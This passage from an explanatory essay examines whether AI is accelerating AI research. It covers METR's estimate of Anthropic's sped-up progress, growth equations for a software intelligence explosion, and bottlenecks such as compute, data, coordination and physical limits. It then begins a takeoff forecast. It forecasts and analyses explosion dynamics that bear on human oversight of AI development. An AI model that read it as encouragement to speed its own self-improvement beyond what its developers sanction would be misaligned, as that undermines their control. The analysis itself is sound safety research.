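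The following month, by contrast, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term broadly, to include AI that only assists people.

Both statements could be true. AI can do a large share of the work while progress stays at its old rate, if the work has become harder. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster over a year, if each release is a smaller improvement. Or the pace may have changed since the October data. The October report is better evidence about the pace up to then, because it was based on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview.

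DeepMind's result doesn't refute METR's, because the companies use different indices and DeepMind may hand less of its research to AI. But it is evidence that access to good coding agents isn't enough to double a developer's pace. Either Anthropic uses these agents much more effectively than DeepMind does, or something else contributes more to Anthropic's acceleration than METR believes.

### Doubts about the estimate

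METR warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The 1.9 comes from dividing Anthropic's later pace by its pace between 2023 and 2025, so if a temporary difficulty held Anthropic back in those years, an ordinary pace afterwards would look like an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 instead. According to Rodriguez, METR's two explanations are that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than theirs. The economist Karthik Tadepalli searched public data for evidence against METR's finding and ended up convinced that the finding was right.

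A company that overtakes its rivals can also change the trend for the whole industry. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives revenue as an example. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even though each company kept to its own trend. The best ECI score also rises faster when a faster-improving company takes the lead. Estimates for one company and for the frontier can therefore differ and both be right.

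METR's time horizons don't clearly confirm that the pace of progress has doubled. In January, METR estimated that the horizon was doubling every 89 days for models released since 2024. If the index rises in step with the logarithm of the horizon, a doubled pace should have cut that doubling time to about 45 days. On the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used in November, the doubling time was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. But they tested only public models, and the tasks differ, so the two estimates aren't strictly comparable.

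The index also relies on tasks that a program or an answer key can grade. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, so scores could start rising faster while messier work improves at the old rate. Naam argues that this gap is widening. The length of task that agents could handle inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader and less well-defined tasks.

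METR says that growth in the AECI has also sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's scores in mathematics haven't accelerated much, even as AI solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Once models answer nearly all of a benchmark's questions correctly, their scores can't rise much further, and those questions are much easier than open problems. METR also says that automating more of the research could make progress faster still.

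Outsiders can't settle most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR had submitted a full report of about 100 pages. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say when they depended on redacted material, but it admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, which METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to combine.

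Ord and dprkay examined the AECI chart because it was the main evidence they could see. Rodriguez reports that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the chart wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. He may be right, but then someone who finds a flaw in the chart can't tell how much it weakens METR's case.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm the company commercially and show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. This argument is reasonable for the details of a training method but harder to apply to every summary statistic, though outsiders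 cannot judge how many of the redactions were necessary without seeing them.

There is some reason to trust METR. It is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access and tokens. It has also contradicted Anthropic. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, that the company had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold in the summer. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the unredacted report, by subpoena if necessary. A second evaluator with the same access could also repeat the analysis and report whether it reached the same figure, without publishing Anthropic's data.

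## Working out whether the feedback loop speeds up or fades

Even if AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, the pace could level off, keep rising or fall back. Better AI adds research labour, but the easiest improvements run out first. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Most analyses of an intelligence explosion compare the two using an equation borrowed from economics. The equation is simplest under full automation, when AI supplies all the labour.

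### The size of an automated workforce

Chan and colleagues based their estimate of 20 million AI researchers on the method in Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. *How many digital workers* estimated that OpenAI produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, based partly on its chips and partly on its message traffic.

Converting tokens into people is harder, and Epoch AI did it in two ways. Someone who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

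The first systems to match top researchers may be far more expensive to run than today's models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers systems that must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. At that rate, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Running costs would fall as software improved, so the high initial costs would mainly delay a large AI workforce rather than prevent it.

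The starting number affects how much research speeds up at first. Whether it keeps speeding up depends on how the workforce grows from there.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues write the growth of software as

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is software quality, for instance how much useful work an AI system gets out of a given amount of compute, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. E is effective research labour, the total work of people and AI systems. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra labour helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while a lower value means that they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

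Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

Doubling the labour therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and doubling software quality divides it by 2^β. If the number of researchers stayed the same, progress would slow as the easy ideas ran out.

Full automation changes this because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k, and the growth rate becomes

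growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is smaller, each takes longer than the last. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up when r is above 1, stays steady at exactly 1 and fades below 1. (Ord uses the same letter for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but the threshold is still 1.)

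Forethought illustrates the idea with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. At first there is one researcher, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes six weeks, and later ones are faster still. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the number of papers per doubling grows less than twofold each time.

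### The same equation with different returns

Chan and colleagues set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI research, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They start from an estimate that software improvements alone now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. After eight or nine doublings, which take about 17 months, the growth rate is ten times its starting value, and progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks.

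If r is 0.73 instead and β is still 1.01, λ is about 0.74, and each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last.

| Doubling of software quality | Months at r = 1.39 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Second | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Third | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.6 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 4.5 | 9.6 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 4.5 | 20.4 |
| All nine together | 17 | 40.5 | 97 |

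Nine doublings make software 512 times as good. At r = 1.39 that takes less than a year and a half, and at r = 0.73 it takes about eight years. Both values are plausible, since 0.73 is the bottom of the 90% interval for one of the three fields.

The speed depends on λ and β individually, not just on r. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because adding researchers tends to duplicate work, so a λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. If λ were 1 and r were still 1.39, β would be 0.72 and reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months instead of 17. If λ stayed at 1.40 but a higher β lowered r to 0.73, each doubling would take about 1.4 times as long as the last.

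A fading loop could still be fast for a while. Forethought describes one in which the first doubling takes one month and each later doubling takes 35% longer. Software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Forethought very roughly compares this to the current yearly improvement from software and hardware combined. Anyone planning to stop adding chips once AI research is fully automated would have to allow for about another year of progress at today's rate.

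### How researchers estimate r

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so the estimates come from human research. If software has improved at a steady rate while research labour also grew at a steady rate, the two effects in the growth-rate formula must have cancelled out. That happens when

r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research labour

Forethought applies this to algorithms in general. In one analysis, the median type of algorithm improved by 28% a year. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates had been growing by about 7% a year, which gives an r of 4. Forethought advises particular caution with this figure, since most programmers don't invent algorithms.

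Forethought takes its estimates of r for particular fields from earlier work by Epoch AI. The central estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates for the other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for finding the best plan within given limits) and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition because it is closest to the AI systems that might automate research.

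In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill updated the estimates. Chan and colleagues report that the updated central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The evidence therefore favours acceleration, most clearly in the field that matters most. However, the intervals would be wider if they allowed for the possibility that the equation is wrong or its inputs are mismeasured.

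Forethought's best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4. It lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to account for the number of chips staying fixed, since past improvements had all come while compute was growing. Most of the original range implied acceleration, but the revised range includes a substantial chance that the feedback loop fades.

### Reasons the true value could be lower or higher

It is hard to decide what A should measure. The number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on how efficiently its models run, but the estimates for AI use training efficiency. Chan and colleagues point out that returns could differ between the two. A developer can also use more efficient training to make a more capable model instead of a cheaper one, and nobody knows how many average researchers one better researcher is worth. Ord considers the usual model of the feedback loop closer to a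 "labour explosion" than an intelligence explosion because the AI researchers increase in number but not in intelligence.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models efficiency gains and capability gains separately. Efficiency gains let a developer do more research with the same chips, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. In the long run, the weaker of these two effects determines how quickly research capacity grows. A developer with excellent returns to efficiency could therefore still see progress fade, because even with millions of AI researchers, its research would be limited by how quickly people could do the remaining tasks.

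Estimates can also credit researchers with progress that came from extra chips, because software and compute improved together and some software improvements matter much more at large scale. The Transformer, for example, beats older designs by a wide margin in big training runs but only slightly in small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hans Gundlach and others which found that pretraining methods became about 2.5 times as efficient each year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale.

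Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show why this matters. Suppose software improvements count only up to a limit set by training compute. Software then progresses steadily while compute grows, but once compute stops growing, further work on software achieves nothing, however high r had seemed. Real improvements aren't all like this, but any that are will make estimates of r too high for judging whether an explosion could happen on a fixed stock of chips.

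The figures for labour are also poor. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas were used. Modern language models, for instance, rely on a way of connecting layers that became popular in computer vision. This omission could make the estimate of r too high or too low, depending on how fast the neighbouring fields grew. If software improved by 60% a year while the number of authors grew by 40%, the estimate of r would be 1.5. If all the relevant labour grew by only 30%, the true r would be 2, and if it grew by 60%, the true r would be 1.

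The equation may also not apply to such large changes. Economists have checked it against growth rates of a few per cent a year, and it puts no limit on how much researchers can achieve by working in parallel. Suppose a developer replaced 2,000 researchers with 20 million AI researchers, a 10,000-fold increase in labour. With λ at 1.40, progress would become about 400,000 times as fast, and software would double in half a minute instead of 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues avoid this implausible result by starting their example at today's pace, but this assumes that the first millions of AI researchers don't speed anything up, which is probably too pessimistic. Forethought guesses that the doubling time would initially fall to a month or two, from the six months it estimated in 2025.

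Other considerations point to a higher r. Most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better reinforcement learning or agent tools. These multiply the gains from pretraining, and Forethought thinks that including them might raise r by up to a factor of two. It suggests a similar adjustment for new capabilities, which have generally added more to AI's usefulness than cost savings have. Chan and colleagues add that one genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could, in which case a more capable model would increase effective labour by more than the equation assumes.

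These adjustments are guesses, and the data may already reflect some of the same improvements. They also need to hold in the future, because r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of what the chips can do. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. Forethought sees no good reason to think they lie just above human level, since human brains were just the first on Earth good enough to do science.

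### The loop before full automation

The equation for full automation doesn't cover the current situation, in which people and AI do research together. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would start to accelerate without any further growth in human labour or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This could begin before AI does all the work. It requires that

return to R&D × effect of capability on research × effect of software on capability > 1

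The first term, the return to R&D, plays the same role as r but counts experiment compute as well as labour. The second is how much more research gets done when models become more capable, and the third is how much more capable models become when software improves. Multiplying the three gives the strength of the whole loop. If a 1% improvement in software eventually leads to a further improvement of more than 1%, the process can keep accelerating by itself.

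They put the return to R&D at about 1, because software efficiency, staff and compute for experiments had all been roughly tripling each year. For the third term, they use Epoch AI's capabilities index, the ECI, which rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows 2.7-fold. A loop strength of 1 therefore requires each extra point on the ECI to increase research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach a loop strength of 1 if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

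The current value seems to be below the threshold. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that they had since become four times as productive, that would be a gain of only about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

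The 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their productivity. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb, even a true fourfold gain would amount to only 5% per point for the company's research as a whole. However, the 9% is an average since early 2025, so the recent rate could be higher. In the October polls, reported productivity was twice as high with Anthropic's best internal model as with Claude Mythos 5. At the threshold of 15% per point, productivity takes about five points to double, so the reported gain would exceed the threshold if the internal model scored less than five points above Mythos 5.

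The other terms are uncertain too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs are now growing much faster than software improves, the return to R&D may be below 1, and the threshold would be higher than 15%.

A loop too weak to sustain an acceleration can still make progress considerably faster. At 9% per point, the loop's strength is a little under 0.6, so each improvement leads to another somewhat more than half as large, which leads to a smaller one, and so on. The total, including the first improvement, is about 2.3 times the first alone. If people and chips keep increasing at a steady rate, the pace of progress would eventually settle at a little over twice what it would be without the loop. METR's finding that Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast as before is therefore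 consistent with a loop well below the threshold.

Crossing the threshold might also speed up progress only temporarily. If AI is good at improving one part of the training process but not another, progress speeds up until the other part accounts for most of the cost, and then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which each new model finds the improvements within its reach and then quickly runs into diminishing returns, leaving the harder work to people. Progress would jump with each generation of models, without a lasting acceleration.

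Even a lasting acceleration might not extend to work that is hard to grade. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. However, their condition leaves out the revenue from better models, which buys more chips and data. This slower loop could help sustain an acceleration that software couldn't sustain alone.

### How the time between rounds shapes the curve

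The growth equation treats progress as continuous, as if every small improvement immediately made the AI researchers better. With r above 1, this implies that software quality becomes infinite within a finite time, which is impossible. In Chan and colleagues' example, it happens after about 19 months, less than two months after the pace has risen tenfold. Researchers don't take this literally. They use the equation for the period before some limit slows progress, and that period could still include an enormous improvement.

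Ord shows that whether software quality becomes infinite depends on the generation time, which is how long one trip around the loop takes. When a microphone picks up its own speaker, the sound gets louder in steps, because it has to travel back to the microphone before it can be amplified again. The steps in AI research are much longer. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number fit into any given period. Each adds a finite amount, so software quality can never become infinite. It can still grow faster than exponentially, with each step multiplying it by more than the last.

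The difference is considerable even in the near term. If new software joined the research workforce only once every three months in the example with r at 1.39, software would take about 27 months to become 512 times as good, instead of 17. Progress would still be accelerating by then, and the next three-month round would bring a fivefold improvement.

Growth could become infinite only if generation times shrank towards zero, fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Ray Solomonoff's model from 1985 works this way. If computers take two years to double in speed, and AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord proves that the improvements can even get smaller with each generation, provided they add up without limit and generation times shrink quickly enough.

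Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short. An agent might rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but such changes probably soon stop helping unless the model itself improves. Ord therefore thinks progress could plausibly go through several phases. It would start out exponential, at the speed of human research, then speed up as AI takes over and the rounds shorten. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would continue exponentially at a much higher, steady rate, before levelling off near some limit on what AI can do.

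Such a course would be hard to recognise while it was happening. During the second phase, monthly growth might rise from 10% to 20% and then 30%. Ord points out that growth rates can rise like this indefinitely without ever leading to an explosion towards infinity, even though the growth equation would suggest one. An estimate of r below 1 over a few months can't rule out an explosion either, because returns might improve later. Ord suggests that developers report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, since a measured return is more informative if one also knows how much shorter the rounds can get.

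Ord also warns against taking too much comfort if the feedback loop wouldn't drive progress to infinity. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed the same, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the earlier rate.

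## Checking what could slow the loop down

The growth equation leaves out every research input except labour, and a shortage of any other input could weaken the loop even if r appears to be well above 1. METR saw no major bottleneck at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but people still direct most of the research there. Limits that have little effect today could become serious once millions of AI researchers compete for the same chips.

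### Compute for experiments

Researchers have to test most ideas before they can trust them, and the tests use chips. If the number of AI researchers grows but the stock of chips doesn't, each researcher can run fewer experiments. How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can make up for the missing experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this too, with research labour and compute as the two inputs.

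Suppose labour and compute start out equally important, and a developer multiplies its labour without adding a chip. Total research effort then grows as follows:

| Increase in labour | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.98-fold | 10-fold | 30-fold |
| 10,000-fold | 2-fold | 100-fold | 2,550-fold |

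Economists call two inputs complements if their elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. At σ = 0.5, research effort can at most double, however many AI researchers the developer runs.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this affects the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of importance must exceed 1. With equal shares, r would have to be above 2, so the loop would fade at the value of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues used. Forethought made the same allowance when it halved its range for r. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But then a fixed team of human researchers could cause one on their own, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

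One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are substitutes, companies should have bought so much more compute that its share of their spending rose, and it did. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour can easily replace each other.

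However, frontier models also grew enormously in those years, and researchers may learn little about a 2024 model from an experiment the size of a 2016 model. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to frontier scale. The cost of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as one would expect if labour can't replace them. The second estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and if σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

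The same 27 observations, one per company per year, are either compatible with an explosion or nearly rule one out, depending on whether experiments must grow along with frontier models. We can't tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The exact fraction doesn't affect σ, but holding it constant also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The fraction itself is doubtful too, given how little of OpenAI's R&D compute went to final training runs in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

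More efficient software wouldn't necessarily remove the bottleneck. A method that halves the compute an experiment needs also lets the developer train a better frontier model on the same chips, and researchers then have to test ideas at that new level. Extrapolating from small runs is a more promising workaround. If experiments at a thousandth of frontier scale reliably predicted full-scale results, a developer could run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale experiment. Researchers already predict some properties of large models from very small ones. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the limit on progress only once, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues also suggest that research could shift towards approaches that use less compute,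 or towards algorithms that don't need experimental testing.

A company could find out whether it has reached this limit by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Cunningham and colleagues propose this as a cheap substitute for an experiment that gives teams random amounts of each. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, compute is the bottleneck. How a developer divides its chips is another clue, because one that keeps moving them from experiments to agents evidently expects more from extra labour than from the experiments it gives up. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used to run coding models suggests that it expected this in the first half of 2026, though the share may have started out tiny.

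### Data and feedback from the world

A lack of training data could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Reinforcement learning partly avoids these problems in mathematics and coding, where a program can grade the model's own attempts. AI research suits this method because an agent can change a training procedure and soon measure whether the result is better. In biology, by contrast, feedback may have to come from slow, noisy or expensive experiments.

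In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) concludes that a laboratory cut off from the economy could automate all its research and still not produce an AI system that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people target it. Reed's premise is that models get good at what they practise. For most work, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job step by step. Training on such text is like learning chess from commentary without seeing the games. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

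Reed considers several ways out. Models could learn more from each example, but that doesn't help if there are no examples. They could practise in simulations, but the laboratory couldn't check those against reality. To simulate a market, it would also have to simulate the preferences of millions of people, who reveal them only by making real choices. The laboratory could also build a system that learns on the job after its release, but researchers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which learning method works best. Reed therefore expects a closed laboratory's models to keep improving on its own tests but improve much less at anything else.

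As evidence for this, Reed cites a finding that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions accepted by the automatic grader of SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real programming problems. If scores can mislead this much in programming, where checking is relatively easy, they could mislead more in business or politics. Reed also points to Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI. Mechanize says an engineer spends about a week on each environment to fix a single weakness in a frontier model, which would make little sense if skills spread easily from one task to another.

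But the argument bears more on how broad an explosion could be than on whether one could happen. The feedback loop requires only skill at AI research, and the laboratory has plenty of data on that. Cunningham and colleagues consider this kind of narrow acceleration, using a model that separates the capabilities that help improve algorithms from those that matter to the wider economy. Ord notes that even unlimited compute might not make current kinds of AI good at tasks whose results are hard to score. A narrow explosion could still have serious consequences, since Chan and colleagues expect that AI might become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman at everything.

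Frontier developers also have contact with other industries through the businesses that buy their models, and they can hire specialists or run experiments of their own. Reed accepts that AI could become superhuman in this way, but expects it to be slow, with companies perhaps mastering one industry at a time. The remaining disagreement is over how much practice an AI that was a much better learner would need in a new field, which nobody has measured. Reed's case seems strongest for work that depends on what other people want, and weaker for fields such as chip design, where engineers already rely on simulators.

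If Reed is right, scores in code and mathematics should rise faster than results on messier work, and models should improve in a new field mainly after companies have started using them there. OpenAI's records already suggest such a gap within AI research, where the tasks that agents complete reliably have lengthened more slowly than benchmark trends implied. A gap there would be a worse sign for the feedback loop than weak results in biology, because the loop depends on real research rather than benchmark scores.

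### Tasks that people still have to do

Amdahl's law also applies to any research tasks that AI can't take over, which economists call weak links. In Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the other tasks limit overall progress. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several economic models in which weak links limit growth. In one of them, by Aghion and colleagues, AI could in principle replace people in generating ideas, but the sectors that are hardest to improve still limit growth.

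Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a more dramatic conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, so better software helps people design better hardware, and vice versa. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't change the basic result if automation advances fast enough.

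The share of AI research that people still do limits how much automation can speed it up. The maximum speedup is 5 times when people do 20% of the work, 10 times when they do 10%, and 20 times when they do 5%. If the human share halves once a year, the maximum doubles once a year, but labour that grows at a constant rate eventually supports only a constant pace of progress. For progress to keep accelerating, each halving has to come sooner than the last. This could happen if every improvement in AI helps automate more of the remaining tasks. The acceleration would stop if even 1% of the work proved impossible to automate, because the speedup could then never exceed 100 times.

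The model by Davidson and colleagues identifies how fast automation would need to be but doesn't predict how fast it will be. Chan and colleagues say there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow the rest. The six-year simulation also relies on hardware research and economic growth, so it doesn't show that software alone could produce an explosion within months. Regulation or slow adoption may also keep people doing tasks that AI could do, so Cunningham and colleagues distinguish research that AI can automate from research that companies have automated.

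Comparing the tasks people still do from one generation of models to the next can reveal a lasting bottleneck. If the list of tasks stops getting shorter, and the hours they take stop falling, further improvements in AI will do little to speed up research. A list that changes without getting shorter is harder to interpret, because people may be moving on to new tasks that AI will soon take over too.

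### Training time and parallel work

Some steps in AI research take a long time however many researchers are available. Much of the computation in a three-month training run must happen in order, because each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the one before. A developer can save time by improving an existing model instead of starting again or, as Chan and colleagues point out, by using more efficient methods to reach the same capability with less training. If efficiency rose fourfold, a 12-week run could produce an equally good model in three weeks. But a developer that uses the whole gain to save time doesn't get a better model, and nobody knows how much time either approach can save.

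Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the same problem affects research as a whole. A manufacturer that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many goods, but if two research teams do the same work, the second discovery is mostly worthless because everyone can already use the first. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test possible improvements, probably several times over.

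Trammell calls the means of dividing and coordinating research "parallelization technology". It includes simulators that let engineers test many designs at once, and systems such as Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project. In his model, whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology to coordinate them, limits progress. If a developer had 20 million AI researchers but could keep only 100,000 usefully busy, it would make no more progress than with 100,000. The model therefore avoids the absurd result that the growth equation gives for a sudden 10,000-fold increase in labour.

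The outcome depends on how quickly the coordination technology improves. If it keeps up with the number of AI researchers, the usual growth equation still applies. If it improves more slowly than the number of AI researchers grows, but faster than the technology frontier advances, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves only enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks that researchers have usually been the scarcer input, so historical estimates of r contain little information about this limit.

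AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the existing ones know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large but finite one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. AI researchers could also speed up progress by becoming more intelligent, even if their number stayed the same.

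Almost nobody has studied how large this effect is. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. At some size, additional agents would mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how easily developers can raise that size limit. The same duplication inside a company would be a warning sign, especially if the number of agents kept growing while the number of distinct useful results didn't.

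### Physical limits

Even if developers overcome all these bottlenecks, r must eventually fall below 1, so the question is how much progress comes first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models how far software is from its limits as a separate quantity. Returns get worse as software approaches those limits, so progress slows before it stops.

Progress may also level off well short of the best possible AI. Ord points out that even a perfect neural network might be far less intelligent than another design running on the same chips. The available training data may lack information that some skills require, or weaknesses in the first system might stall the process early. Different intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels.

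Some parts of AI software have obvious limits. For example, Cunningham and colleagues note that low-level code running at 50% efficiency can at most double in speed. Other parts have improved by several orders of magnitude. The compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or nine and a half doublings in efficiency. In an example by Chan and colleagues, the pace of progress rises tenfold after eight or nine doublings. This assumes that software can improve by nearly as much again as it has since 2019, without more chips.

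With less room for improvement, the acceleration would be smaller. In the same example, the pace of progress is proportional to software quality raised to the power of 0.39. If software could improve only tenfold before reaching its limits, progress would get at most about 2.5 times as fast as it was at the start of full automation. If software could improve a thousandfold, progress could get about 15 times as fast. Both speedups are probably overestimates, because returns would worsen as software improved.

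A slowdown alone would be weak evidence of such a limit, since a shortage of compute or data could also cause one. The evidence would be stronger if a developer gave its AI researchers more chips, more data and better ways of working together, and the improvements they made still kept getting smaller.

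## Building and judging a takeoff forecast

A takeoff forecast turns estimates of uplift, acceleration and returns to research effort into dates. The forecaster picks a few milestones, such as AI that can do all of a company's coding, and dates the first one by extending a trend. For each later milestone, the forecaster estimates how much more research it requires and how much faster AI makes that research. Finally, the forecaster estimates where the growth ends. Any of these choices can shift the forecast dates by years.

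### Dating the first milestone

Forecasters often start from time horizons, which have grown fairly steadily and come in units that people understand. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months, down from an earlier seven. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours when it came out in February 2026. The time until models reach a longer horizon is

wait = d × log₂(h/h₀)

where d is the doubling time, h₀ is the starting horizon and h is the horizon that the milestone requires. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 167 times as long as 12 hours, so it takes 7.4 doublings to get there. At four months each, models would complete half of all year-long tasks by July 2028.

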